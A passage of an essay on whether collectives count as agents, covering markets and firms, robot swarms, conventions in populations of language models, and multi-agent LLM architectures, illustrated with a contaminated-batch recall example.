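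Z(p) = Σ (Dᵢ(p) − eᵢ).

If every consumer has the kind of preferences that textbooks assume, Z has three properties:

- It is continuous, so a tiny change in prices never makes it jump.
- p · Z(p) = 0, which means that the goods people want to acquire are worth as much as the goods they want to give up.
- Z(λp) = Z(p) for any positive number λ, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that the rationality of individual consumers guarantees only these three properties of total excess demand. For any function with these properties and any minimum price, however low, some population of rational consumers has exactly that total excess demand at all prices above the minimum. The population needs no more people than there are goods. The total can therefore violate the weak axiom even when every consumer satisfies it.

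The theorem concerns possible populations, and total demand in many actual ones may be more consistent. If each person's purchases obey the law of demand, which roughly means that people buy less when prices rise and more when they fall, then the total obeys it too. Ann and Ben both break this law. Ann, for example, buys less wine in the week when it is cheaper, because bread takes all her money. Such large effects are less likely for goods that take up a small share of people's income.

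Real economies don't behave much like a single consumer. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built a model with many different households and asked what single household would have produced the same total work and spending. That household would need either unstable preferences or a utility function without the usual diminishing returns, and they note that economists often find the same with American data. We can predict little from a household whose preferences have to change to fit the data.

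### When many buyers behave like one

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman studied when a population does behave like one consumer. His condition is that each person's demand has the form

Dᵢ(p, yᵢ) = dᵢ(p) + α(p)yᵢ,

where yᵢ is her income. People may differ in dᵢ, but α is the same for all of them, so everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way. Total demand then depends on total income, regardless of who has it.

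For example, suppose Ann now first buys two loaves and Ben first buys two bottles, and each then spends half of their remaining money on bread and half on wine. Together they buy what one shopper with 24 dollars would buy if she first bought two loaves and two bottles and then split the rest equally between bread and wine. Moving 3 dollars from Ann to Ben doesn't change the total amount of bread or wine they buy. Kirman thinks few economists would find such conditions plausible.

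Sellers need no such condition. If farmers take the price of wheat as given and maximize profit, their total output is what a single owner of all the farms would choose at that price. This is because the owner would grow another tonne on any farm where it cost less than the price, and each farmer does the same on her own land.

If successful prediction were enough for agency, ten thousand farmers who had never met could be one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* mentions a market of buyers and sellers as a possible collective agent whose members have different objectives. Someone who finds this absurd might reject the predictive criterion, though its supporters might instead accept that markets can be agents.

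Both can be right if the predictions must also hold when the members would gain by acting together. Suppose two farmers each have 10 tonnes of harvested wheat and are the only sellers. If they bring Q tonnes to market, the price per tonne is 300 − 10Q dollars. When both sell everything, the price is 100 dollars and they earn 1,000 each. A single owner would sell only 15 tonnes, at 150 dollars each, and earn 2,250 instead of 2,000. But a farmer who holds back 5 tonnes on her own earns only 750. The two therefore sell everything, while the single-owner model wrongly predicts that they will sell 15 tonnes.

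A cartel that assigned each farmer a quota would pass this test. Two farmers with no agreement might also pass, if each feared that the other would retaliate next year by selling more. Passing once would therefore be weak evidence of a group agent.

Treating the market as a single shopper also fails when a change affects people differently. Suppose Ann and Ben each divide their spending equally between bread and wine, at week 1 prices. Together they buy 12 loaves and 6 bottles, whether they have 12 dollars each or Ann has 20 and Ben has 4. Now the shop limits each customer to 6 loaves. If their incomes are equal, nothing changes, but if Ann has 20 dollars, she can buy only 6 loaves and spends her other 14 dollars on wine, so the total becomes 8 loaves and 8 bottles. Kirman gives a similar example from finance, in which a margin rule affects only some investors, and the single investor who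 represented the market before the rule no longer represents it afterwards.

Kirman has another, less relevant objection to representative consumers. In an example by Michael Jerison, one consumer's choices match the total choices of two people, but she prefers situation a to situation b while both of them prefer b. Kirman rightly concludes that economists shouldn't use her preferences to judge policies. But a group agent can also disagree with all its members, as the city did with both of its departments when it decided to close its bridge. The difference is that the city's staff act on its conclusion, whereas nobody acts on the preferences of a consumer who exists only in an economist's model.

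Even if a single consumer could stand in perfectly for all the buyers, the market would still need sellers. Kirman notes that models with one representative individual often contain no trade.

### Prices that resemble beliefs

Prediction markets are a harder case. People in these markets trade contracts that pay, say, 1 dollar if an event happens. If a contract on a flood this spring costs 63 cents, observers often read the price as a 63 per cent probability of a flood. The price tends to rise when forecasters expect heavy rain and fall when they expect a dry month.

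Traders also have a reason to keep such prices consistent. Suppose the contract on a flood costs 63 cents and the contract on no flood costs 45. Someone who sells one of each receives $1.08 and later pays out exactly $1. Sales like this push the prices down until they add up to about $1. The software panel has no such correction when it takes a majority vote on each question.

Prices don't match probabilities exactly. A homeowner may pay more for flood contracts than she expects to get back from them, because they work as insurance. But people's beliefs can be distorted too, and the price still seems to represent how likely a flood is.

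The market has no goal for its representation of the flood risk to serve. The price can reach 90 cents without anyone filling a sandbag. If a town had a rule that its engineers close the floodgates whenever the price is above 80 cents, the price would help to guide an action, but the action would be the town's, and so would the goal of staying dry. The town would be using the market as an instrument, like a river gauge.

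### What a firm adds

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. He answered that using prices is costly, because somebody has to find out what they are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many such contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits in return for pay. This contract can leave the details open, which is useful when nobody knows yet what work will be needed. A worker then moves from one department to another because a manager tells him to, even if relative prices haven't changed.

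Coase wanted to explain why firms exist and didn't ask whether they are agents, but the relationship he described gives a firm much of what the tin market lacks. When tin becomes scarce, a soup company's board can decide to switch to jars and tell all its departments to change together. If the purchasing department orders glass while the packing department orders more lids for tins, a manager responsible for both can notice the conflict and has the authority to resolve it. The order for glass is the company's act because the company's rules authorize the purchasing department to place it.

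The same goes for consistency between choices. If Ann and Ben were two restaurants in a hotel with a shared budget of 24 dollars, an auditor could ask the hotel's buyer why she had chosen each basket over the other. She might have a good reason, such as the restaurants serving different customers. If not, she could change what she buys. But if Ann and Ben are strangers in a shop, there is nobody the auditor could ask this question.

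Having a boss isn't enough to make a firm a group agent, since one entrepreneur may decide everything, as the spokesperson does for Hobbes's merchants. A firm also doesn't need a boss to be a group agent, because partners who vote and then keep to the result have made a common plan too, and each may have to carry out her part even when she could get a better deal elsewhere.

The line between firms and markets is not sharp. Coase mentions that a department store can assign floor space by order or let its sections bid for it. In the Lancashire cotton industry, a weaver could rent power and a place to work, and get looms and yarn on credit. Coase expected a firm to grow until organizing one more transaction inside it cost as much as making it on the market or having another firm organize it.

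### Markets of AI agents

In 2025 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues discussed "virtual agent economies", in which AI agents trade with one another. *From AGI to ASI* draws on their work to describe how agents that respond only to local incentives might together solve problems faster than ever before, in ways that no participant understands. It considers this a possible route to superintelligence, but that is a claim about capability. The tin market already uses more knowledge than any one trader has, without having a goal. An economy of AI agents could do the same on a much larger scale and still be an aggregate rather than an agent.

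The paper also claims that group agents may emerge from the market dynamics of AI services as well as by design. It doesn't explain how, but Coase suggests a way. Agents that often hire one another could avoid the cost of repeated bidding by making one standing agreement. If this let them undercut their competitors, other agents would have a reason to copy them. Organizations would then form inside the market without anyone planning them, but the market itself would still not be an agent.

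It is unclear whether AI makes this more likely. Software can compare offers and agree on terms very quickly, which lowers the cost of using a market and so weakens Coase's reason for having firms. But AI may also make central direction easier. *From AGI to ASI* points out that AI agents can exchange information at very high bandwidth, so an AI chief executive might in some sense talk to every employee, and the employees could even be copies of one model. The paper leaves open which forms of organization will arise in which situations.

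To see what would have to change, recall the market of trading agents that offered to check a long contract. Suppose the tax agent reports that payments under clause 14 are deductible, and the liability agent reports that clause 14 is void, so nobody will ever make those payments. Each agent has delivered what it sold. The client has two reports that don't fit together, and none of the agents will reconcile them unless somebody pays for that as well. The following additions would make the traders more like an organization:

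- a standing agreement to accept assignments within certain limits, in place of a separate bid for each clause
- a common record of what they have concluded and promised, which they all work from
- a procedure that compares new reports with the record and can require an agent to revise its report
- a shared budget with an agreed purpose, for which an agent may have to turn down better-paid work
- a rule about whose signature commits them all, so that the client can hold the group to its opinion on clause 14.

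A shared budget or a signature rule alone would do little to make a group an agent. Agents that shared only a budget might be no more than an investment pool, and a shell company could have a signature rule. The record and the checking procedure would do most to give the group a consistent view, provided that its members acted on that view.

An observer could test whether the agents are separate traders or members of an organization by offering the tax agent twice its fee to abandon the job. A separate trader would leave if the offer was worth more than the penalty for breaking its contract. A member of an organization might leave too, but the remaining members would reassign the tax work and pay for it from the shared budget, or warn the client that the opinion would be late. In a market, another tax agent would also take over if the client offered to pay, but the liability agent would have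 no reason to look for one.

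## Can a swarm without a leader be an agent?

The units of a swarm usually all contribute to one result, unlike traders in a market, who have separate goals. Yet each unit responds only to its neighbours and its immediate surroundings. Pettit accepts a beehive as an agent, and roboticists have built swarms that choose a site in much the way honeybees choose a nest. Robot swarms that only carry out a plan somebody has given them have a weaker claim to agency.

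### A thousand robots form a shape

A Kilobot is a robot about three centimetres wide that moves by vibrating and exchanges infrared messages with nearby robots. In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal gave 1,024 Kilobots the same program and the same picture of a shape, and left them to arrange themselves into it.

The robots begin packed together, with no information about where they are. A researcher places four specially programmed robots beside them to mark where the shape should start. Robots on the outside of the pack then move around its edge, a few at a time, until they reach the four. Each robot calculates its own coordinates from its distances to at least three neighbours that already have theirs. Once inside the outline, a robot keeps moving until it is about to leave it or meets a stationary robot in the same layer, then stops permanently. The swarm formed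 two different shapes this way, each in about 12 hours and without human intervention.

The robots also detect one another's faults. A robot with a jammed motor can't sense that it has stopped, but the distances between it and its neighbours no longer change as they should. It can then reset its motors, or signal the others to go around it.

Kavli Foundation's *A Self-Organizing Thousand-Robot Swarm* quotes Nagpal's remark that at some level "you just see the collective as an entity to itself". The swarm has something like a representation of its own, since the robots together maintain and keep correcting a map of positions. But it can cope with very few changes. If somebody scooped a corner out of a finished shape, no robot would move to fill the gap, and the researchers left recovery from large-scale damage to future work. The swarm also doesn't choose the shape. Rubenstein told National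 Geographic, in *a swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*, that he would eventually like robots to respond to their surroundings as fire ants do, forming a bridge when they reach water without being given a picture of one.

### A hundred robots choose between two sites

In *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*, Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016) had a swarm of 100 robots choose between two sites. The robots started in the middle of an arena nearly two metres long, with site A at one end and site B at the other. Beacons at each site broadcast its quality, which the researchers had set twice as high for A. Half the robots initially favoured A and half favoured B.

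Each robot repeats the same cycle. It travels to the site it favours, measures its quality, and returns to the middle. It then wanders while advertising that site for a time proportional to its quality, on average 8.4 minutes for A and 4.2 for B. In the last three seconds of that time, it records which sites its neighbours are advertising, adds its own, and adopts the majority choice.

The researchers ran the experiment 20 times, for 90 minutes each, and a large majority of the robots ended up favouring A every time. In ten runs, a robot could count at most four neighbours, and the swarm reached 90 per cent agreement after roughly 66 to 80 minutes. In the other ten, it could count up to 24, and reaching the same level of agreement took 55 to 69 minutes. Complete agreement almost never occurred, possibly because some robots had flat batteries or faulty motors. In the researchers' mathematical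 model, larger neighbourhoods make the swarm faster but less accurate, because the better site needs more initial supporters to win.

#### Why longer advertising works

The effect is easiest to calculate for the simpler rule that Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo use in *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*, on which each robot copies one neighbour at random. Suppose that robots advertise A for twice as long as B, and that they all choose again at the end of each round. If x is the share of robots that favour A, the probability that a robot copies an advertisement for A is

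2x / (2x + (1 − x)).

The odds in favour of A therefore double each round, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1, 8:1 and 16:1, and A's share rises from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94. If A were only 10 per cent better than B, the odds would grow by a tenth each round and take about 29 rounds to reach 16:1.

The table compares copying with a simplified majority rule, in which each robot reads three random advertisements and adopts the option that appears in at least two of them. The figures are A's share of the swarm.

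| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one neighbour | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Majority of three | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copy one neighbour | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Majority of three | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

If the robots start evenly split, the swarm settles on the better site sooner under the majority rule. But if only a tenth of them favour that site at the start, the swarm rejects it under the majority rule and still chooses it under copying. This simple model leaves out chance. In a real swarm, a site with only a handful of supporters can lose them all by bad luck under either rule.

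### Where are the swarm's belief and goal?

Each robot advertises the site it favours according to that site's quality, and robots in the middle of the arena encounter more advertisements for A than for B. The comparison happens through these encounters, so no robot has to compare the two sites itself. This is the best argument for attributing some processing to the swarm rather than to its members.

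The proportion of robots that favour A is the nearest thing the swarm has to a belief that A is better. It depends on the quality of the sites, it can be high even when A is worse, and it determines where most of the robots go, though no single robot has access to it. By contrast, the price of a flood contract doesn't guide any action by the market itself.

The goal is harder to find. The swarm favours good sites because every robot carries its own copy of a rule that makes it advertise better sites for longer. If a programmer reversed that rule, the same swarm would settle on the worse site. Valentini and colleagues describe collective decision-making as a behaviour that "implements agency at the swarm level", but they are writing about engineering and don't defend a theory of agency.

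On the functional account, a swarm can be an agent even if its designers chose its goal, just as Pettit's tidying robot is an agent with a goal its designer chose. One could still object that the goal belongs to the designers, since the swarm doesn't meet Barandiaran and his colleagues' condition of normativity. A bad choice doesn't harm the swarm, whereas a bee colony that picks a bad nest may die.

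A more serious difficulty is that everything this swarm does may come from one simple mechanism, which was Bennett's reason for not ascribing desires to a thermostat. The proportion of robots favouring A is both the swarm's judgement about which site is better and its decision to go to A. A person who believes that A is the better site can combine that belief with other goals, and so might fence A off or stay away for a season to let it recover, but the swarm can't combine its judgement with any other goal.

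### If the better option changes

Suppose A's share has reached 0.94 and B then becomes twice as good as A. With copying, the odds in favour of A halve each round, so the swarm is evenly divided again after four rounds and then moves to B. But if every robot had already come to favour A, none would visit B and discover that it had improved. Siemensma, Travassos and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments*, call this decision lock-in, a state that the swarm cannot leave whatever it observes. Under the majority rule, the swarm would stay with A even if six robots in a hundred still favoured B, because those six would switch to A. The Kilobot experiment therefore shows that a swarm can form a correct view, but not that it can revise one.

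A jury can't revise its verdict after it dissolves either, but by then its work is done. A swarm that keeps foraging at A is still acting on a view that it no longer updates in response to the facts.

#### The cost of independent opinions

Engineers can prevent lock-in by keeping some disagreement in the swarm. *Bayesian Decentralized Decision-making for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) mentions stubborn robots, which never change their opinion, and robots that occasionally switch opinion independently of their neighbours. These remedies can also stop a swarm from reaching a decision. Suppose that in the doubling example one robot in five ignores its neighbours each round and picks B, perhaps because B is easier to find. A's share then settles at 0.60, although A is still twice as good.

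Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, using mathematical models, simulations and 24 experiments on 50 Kilobots. They found that stubborn robots, corrupted messages and robots that form opinions from what they sense on the floor have mathematically equivalent effects. Swarms whose robots copied their neighbours chose well without these influences but often became deadlocked with them.

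A rule based on honeybees, called cross-inhibition, did better. A robot that receives a conflicting opinion becomes undecided instead of adopting it, and only undecided robots take up a neighbour's opinion. Swarms using this rule decided faster and more cohesively across a wide range of biased conditions. This is evidence that a swarm can keep to a goal despite interference. It is weaker evidence that a swarm can revise a decision, because the test was whether the swarm would choose the better option, not whether it would give that option up if another became better.

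#### Discarding old evidence

In simulation, Siemensma and colleagues had five or eight robots judge whether a floor had more black or white tiles, then reversed the proportions halfway through a 20-minute run. Each robot counted its own samples and those it received from its neighbours.

Old counts make such a robot slow to respond. If it has 600 samples from a floor that is 70 per cent white, and the floor becomes 30 per cent white, it needs another 600 before its two totals are equal. The researchers therefore have each robot keep a running sum of how far new samples depart from what it expects, with a small deduction each time so that chance variation doesn't build up. When the sum passes a threshold, the robot discards its counts and starts again. In this example, a threshold of 10 would trigger a reset after roughly 30 samples. This method gave more accurate beliefs over time than two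 earlier methods when the change was large, but when it was small, only if every robot could communicate with every other.

The swarm's adaptation isn't strong evidence of a group agent, because each robot detects the change by itself, and one robot alone could do the same with fewer samples. In the site experiment, by contrast, the swarm made a comparison that no single robot had to make.

*SubCDM* (Fuady, Tarapore and Soorati, 2025) reports a more collective kind of adjustment. In a simulation of 100 robots, only a subset takes part in a decision, and the robots use local information to enlarge that subset when agreement is harder to reach and shrink it when agreement is easier. The subset's decisions were about as accurate as the whole swarm's. A swarm that uses more robots for harder decisions is regulating its own deliberation to some extent, even though an engineer wrote the rule.

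### Language models that settle on a name

Software agents can also coordinate without a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each interaction, the program paired two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five interactions. Its instructions described a game with one partner and offered no reward for agreement across the whole population.

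The populations nonetheless agreed on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about fifteen rounds, and with the least advanced it took longer. Populations of 200 agents agreed at a similar speed. The models are now old, the newest dating from mid-2024.

The researchers then offered only the letters Q and M. Agents with no memory showed no significant preference between them, yet with two of the models all 40 populations settled on M. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 26 chose M and 14 chose Q. The bias comes from small differences in how agents respond to mixed experience, which accumulate as agents meet. For example, a Llama 3.1 agent that played M and met Q, and then played Q and met M, chose M next with probability 0.85. When the letters were swapped, it chose Q with probability 0.45.

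#### Minorities that overturn a convention

Finally, the researchers added committed agents, which always used the rival letter, to populations that had already agreed. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn each convention.

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
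| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. At the other extreme, Llama 2 populations gave up M only when two thirds of the agents, a majority, opposed it.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions emerged spontaneously. They asked 14 models about the game, and most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. The agents might therefore be reproducing research from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation has a built-in rule favouring the last successful word.

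*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli 2025) argues that agents who only repeated their first success would prevent general agreement, because different pairs would hold on to different letters. Such agents also wouldn't give in to a committed minority. When the researchers asked the models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent.

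That last result matters more for group agency than the dispute about training data. These agents can't intend that the population agree on a letter, because they don't take themselves to be in a population. So they don't act jointly in Bratman's sense, and they have nothing like the collective acceptance that Tuomela requires. If the population is an agent, it must be one without shared intentions among its members, as a beehive is.

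#### Is the convention a group attitude?

The convention doesn't seem to be an attitude of the group, even though it belongs to the population as a whole, usually lasts, and couldn't have been predicted by testing agents with no memory. The letter M doesn't represent anything. No fact about the world makes it a better choice than Q, and the population doesn't use it to achieve anything further. Similarly, a country doesn't hold a view about handshakes just because its people have come to share the habit of greeting one another with one.

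We could make Q the right choice for the population by rewarding matches on Q more than matches on M. But a population that had already settled on M might still keep it, just as the two programming agents kept using the old file format.

Larger populations don't seem to be more flexible. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow the majority when choosing between two opinions, in groups of 20 to 500. This tendency stayed the same or grew slightly with group size, while the agents' own bias towards one of the opinions tended to shrink. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that above a critical size, simulations of a coordination game match the predictions of a set of equations. Such a population can be predicted accurately without reference to beliefs or goals, so interpretivists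 have little reason to ascribe any to it.

### When the minority is right

A dissenting minority should find it easier to move a minimal agent towards the truth than away from it. If a population changes its view whenever enough members insist, whether or not they are right, social pressure alone can explain the change, as we would expect of an aggregate.

Suppose 95 robots favour site A, five favour site B, and the swarm uses the copying rule. If B has become twice as good as A, the share favouring B rises from 5 per cent to 63 per cent after five rounds. If B is instead still half as good as A, but the five robots misjudge it as twice as good in the first round, their advertising raises B's share to nearly 10 per cent in that round. The robots they recruited then visit B, measure its real quality and advertise it only briefly, so B's share falls below 3 per cent after two more rounds.

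Under the majority rule that the 100 Kilobots used, a minority this small would probably lose in both cases. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' version of the naming game, where neither letter was right, five committed agents could overturn either letter in a Claude population.

An experimenter could run the two robot cases and then repeat them with communication switched off. Without messages, at most the five robots would favour B. Suppose the connected swarm moves to B when the report is true and stays with A when it is false. The difference then depends on how the robots are connected, which gives some reason to call the swarm a minimal agent.

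Someone who regards the swarm as an aggregate could accept this result and still say that the swarm answers only one question, by one fixed method. The experimenter could test whether it pursues its goal in other ways by blocking the path to B once the swarm had settled there. If the robots got around the obstacle only because a programmer had foreseen it and given each robot a rule for going around it, that rule would explain their success, and ascribing a goal to the swarm would add little.

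## Which language-model architectures meet the conditions?

A language model can respond to an obstacle in more ways than a robot with one rule for going around it. But several flexible models don't make a group agent unless something joins their findings and goals. We can look for whatever does this in the design of an engineered system, but it is harder to find in the unplanned collective of 2026.

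Suppose a food company finds salmonella in a jar of peanut butter. It asks a system of language models to identify the contaminated batch and order shops to stop selling it. In its report, the laboratory lists the sample as taken from batch 41 on 3 March, but the factory's records show that it made batch 41 on 5 March. The sample can't be older than the batch, so one document must be wrong. The laboratory misread a label, and a photograph in the file shows that the jar came from batch 14.

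To pass the test, the system has to notice the conflict, find out which document is wrong, and recall batch 14 instead of batch 41. A single agent can fail it too. *KC-Bench* (2026) tests whether single agents identify a conflict between their sources before they act. In an example from *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's memory holds one address for publishing a program while its instruction file requires another. An agent that always follows the file will act without resolving the conflict.

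### Five readers and a vote

In an ensemble, five models each read the whole file and name a batch. A program counts the answers and sends a recall order for the most common one. If three models overlook the dates and answer 41, while two notice them, look at the photograph and answer 14, the program recalls batch 41.

The conflict has been resolved in the reasoning of two models but not in the system as a whole. The program receives only batch numbers, so the reasons behind the two dissenting votes can't affect the outcome. The company's goal appears in the question each model received and in the code that turns the winning number into an order. The winning number is the only thing resembling a group belief, and the decision procedure is the vote count.

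An ensemble may still do better than one model. If each model is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right about 94 per cent of the time. If the models are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) observes that several systems described as multi-agent amount to a majority vote or something similar.

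### A pipeline that passes the mistake on

A pipeline might have three components. The reader takes the batch number from the laboratory's report and writes "contaminated batch: 41". The tracer looks up batch 41 in the factory's records and lists its date of manufacture and the shops that received it. The sender fills in the orders and sends them.

The tracer's list contains the date that should raise doubts, but the tracer can't compare it with the sampling date because the reader left that out. Even if the tracer added a warning, the sender's form has no space for one, and no step sends the work back to the reader. The document that the components pass along is the closest thing the system has to a set of beliefs. Each component has its own instructions, and the decision procedure is the order in which the components run.

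*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real failure of this kind. In a sequential pipeline, the later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found substantial evidence. Such failures are easy to miss because multi-agent systems often finish a faulty run without an error message, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for these systems.

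A developer can build in checks. MetaGPT, an early framework for writing software, gives its agents jobs such as product manager and engineer and has them pass documents along a fixed workflow. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) credits such workflows with limiting the spread of invented facts. If the peanut butter pipeline had a component that compared the two dates and sent mismatches back to the reader, it could pass the test. It would then have the feedback step that Pettit recommends for committees, but only for conflicts that the developer had foreseen.

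#### Can the pipeline intend what no component intends?

No component of the pipeline has the goal of recalling the contaminated batch, but the pipeline as a whole might. In *Group Intentions* (1990), Singh developed a theory for such cases. Leading theories in AI at the time held that a group intended something only if its members had a mutual belief that they all intended it, meaning that each member believed it, believed that the others believed it, and so on without end. Singh objected that agents can't establish mutual belief when messages may be delayed or lost. He also argued that a group with one member ought to intend whatever that member intends, but on these theories it would do so only if the member also had an endless series of beliefs about its own intention.

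Singh instead derives a group's intentions from its internal structure and its members' strategies. A team of builders can intend to put the roof on after the walls, even if the crew that builds the walls doesn't care about the roof and leaves for another job. The structure also determines whose intentions count. For example, the United Nations Security Council intends to censure a country only if a majority of its members do and none of the five permanent members objects.

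He describes strategies in a small formal language of conditions to achieve, conditions to wait for, sequences, choices and loops. The pipeline's strategy is roughly

do(batch named); do(shops listed); do(order sent).

A system that could repair the conflict would need a loop before the last step:

while the dates conflict, do(sources rechecked).

Singh meant his theory to cover ant colonies, whose members may not know they are in a group, so it doesn't matter that no component knows the pipeline's whole plan. Under the theory, it is reasonable to say the pipeline intends to recall a batch. List and Pettit would also ask what happens when the pipeline's findings conflict, and its strategy has no step for that.

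### How an orchestrator handles the conflict

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains how the company designed an orchestrator for its own product. A lead agent analyses the user's question, makes a plan, and saves it to memory, because the surrounding software cuts off any text the lead can read beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The lead then uses a tool to start subagents, which search in parallel, judge what they find, and report back. It combines their reports and either starts more subagents or finishes, after which another agent adds the citations.

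The division of labour depends on how well the lead explains the tasks. Early versions gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

In the peanut butter case, the lead might give the laboratory's report to one subagent and the factory's records to another. The laboratory subagent reports that batch 41 contained salmonella, and the factory subagent reports that batch 41 went to sixty shops. Neither has reason to think dates matter, so neither mentions them, and the lead recalls batch 41. If both subagents included the dates, the lead could notice the mismatch, have a new subagent check the photograph, and recall batch 14.

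*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) measured how often conflicts between documents disappear at each stage. Workers' reports left out at least one of the conflicting claims in 73.2 per cent of cases when two workers had each read one of the documents, and in 50.5 per cent when a single worker had read both. When both claims reached the lead, it flagged 17.1 per cent of conflicts if the claims came from separate workers and 72.2 per cent if one contributor supplied both.

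Multiplying the rates for the two stages suggests that the lead would flag roughly 5 per cent of conflicts when the evidence is divided between workers and 36 per cent when it isn't. List and Pettit allow an agent to be inconsistent some of the time, but a system that misses about 95 per cent of conflicts is not consistent for the most part.

Systems that had to delegate found more of the relevant documents than a single agent did, but detected fewer conflicts overall. Systems did best when delegation was optional and the lead agent could read the sources itself. So letting one component see more of the evidence was the most reliable way to give the system a consistent view.

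### One agent using tools, or a group?

If the lead does notice the conflict and correct the recall, the lead alone may be the agent. It holds the plan, decides whether a report matters, and calls a subagent just as it calls a search engine. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a blog post about the research system, says he had already seen Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, pass some of its research to a "sub-agent" through a tool call. Similarly, we wouldn't say that a woman who consults a map, a thermometer and a librarian has formed a group agent with them.

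Kim and colleagues instead call a system a single agent if everything happens in one loop controlled by one language model, even if the model uses tools. They call it a multi-agent system if it contains several such loops that communicate. This definition is convenient for comparing costs, but under it a lead agent and the one subagent it starts to look up a postcode count as a multi-agent system. We can't tell from the number of loops which of them determine the system's views.

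A defender of the group reading could point out that subagents choose what to search for, judge which sources to trust and decide what to leave out, so what the lead believes depends on their judgement. A chief executive depends on her departments in the same way, and few people would call her staff tools. But depending on someone's judgement isn't enough to make them part of the same group, since she also depends on weather forecasters who are not part of her company.

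Replacing the subagents with search programs that returned exactly the same text would not help determine whether the system is a group agent. The lead would act as before, but so would a company if a director were replaced with a recording that cast the same votes.

Suppose the lead's saved plan wrongly says that batch 41 is contaminated, and the factory subagent discovers the date. In the system that Anthropic described in 2025, this subagent can mention the date in its report, but it can't alert the laboratory subagent or stop the recall. The lead waits for each set of subagents to finish and can't redirect them while they work. If the lead overlooks the date, no other component can act on it. The system resembles Hobbes's company of merchants, which may be only one agent with helpers.

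The 2025 system is therefore best described as one agent, made up of the lead and its memory, which uses the subagents as tools. One could instead count the whole system as the agent. The subagents would then be parts of it, as eyes are parts of an animal, but that would not make them members of a group.

A fairly small change would make it more plausible that the system is a group agent. Suppose the factory subagent could block any order for a batch whose dates didn't match, and the lead had to answer its objection before the order went out. Then neither could settle the recall alone, and the outcome would depend on a rule that applied to both. It wouldn't matter much if each subagent lasted only a few minutes, as long as its successors had the same authority.

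### Peers who share a record

The fourth arrangement has no lead agent. A laboratory agent, a factory agent and a shop agent write their findings in a shared record, and each chooses its next step based on what the record contains. A program compares every new entry with the earlier ones and marks conflicting entries as disputed. The company does not let an order go out while any entry about it is marked as disputed.

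The laboratory agent writes that the sample came from batch 41 on 3 March, but the factory agent writes that the factory didn't make batch 41 until 5 March. The program marks the batch number as disputed, so the shop agent has to stop writing to the shops that stock batch 41. An idle agent takes up the dispute, checks the photograph and corrects the number to 14. The shop agent then starts new letters.

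The group's beliefs are the entries in the record, each with a status showing whether the agents should rely on it. Its goal is the task in the record, along with the rules that make the agents work on it. Its decision procedure consists of the checks and the rule for settling disputes. The system can detect a conflict between the two documents even if no agent has read both.

*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory that works in much this way. Simple checks look for contradictions whenever an agent writes to the memory, and a language model handles only those the checks can't resolve. In a test that used conflicting claims, with hints about the sources removed, the system answered 97 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 61 per cent for the best method that only combined the agents' answers. Removing either the checks or the model that reconciled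 claims lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 points.

These removals are good evidence that the mechanism for settling conflicts improves the system's performance. But the test scored answers to questions, which is like checking whether the record ends up with the right batch number. It doesn't establish that the shop agent would stop writing its letters. Also, if one model settled every dispute at its own discretion, that model might be the real agent, like the lead in Anthropic's system.

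Peers without such a mechanism may do no better than an ensemble. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a case in which mutual criticism made a team drop a correct minority view, and another in which agents seeking consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates. If some agents proposed removing batch 14 from the shelves and others batch 41, settling near the midpoint could lead them to remove batch 27, which none of them had proposed.

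The choice of software doesn't determine how the agents are arranged. AutoGen, an early framework from Microsoft, lets developers build applications out of agents that exchange messages. These agents could be peers, but La Malfa and colleagues understand Microsoft to regard them as components that solve a task managed by an orchestrator.

### The four architectures compared

| | Ensemble | Pipeline | Orchestrator | Peers with a shared record |
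|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representational states | The winning answer | The document passed along | The lead's text and memory | The entries in the record |
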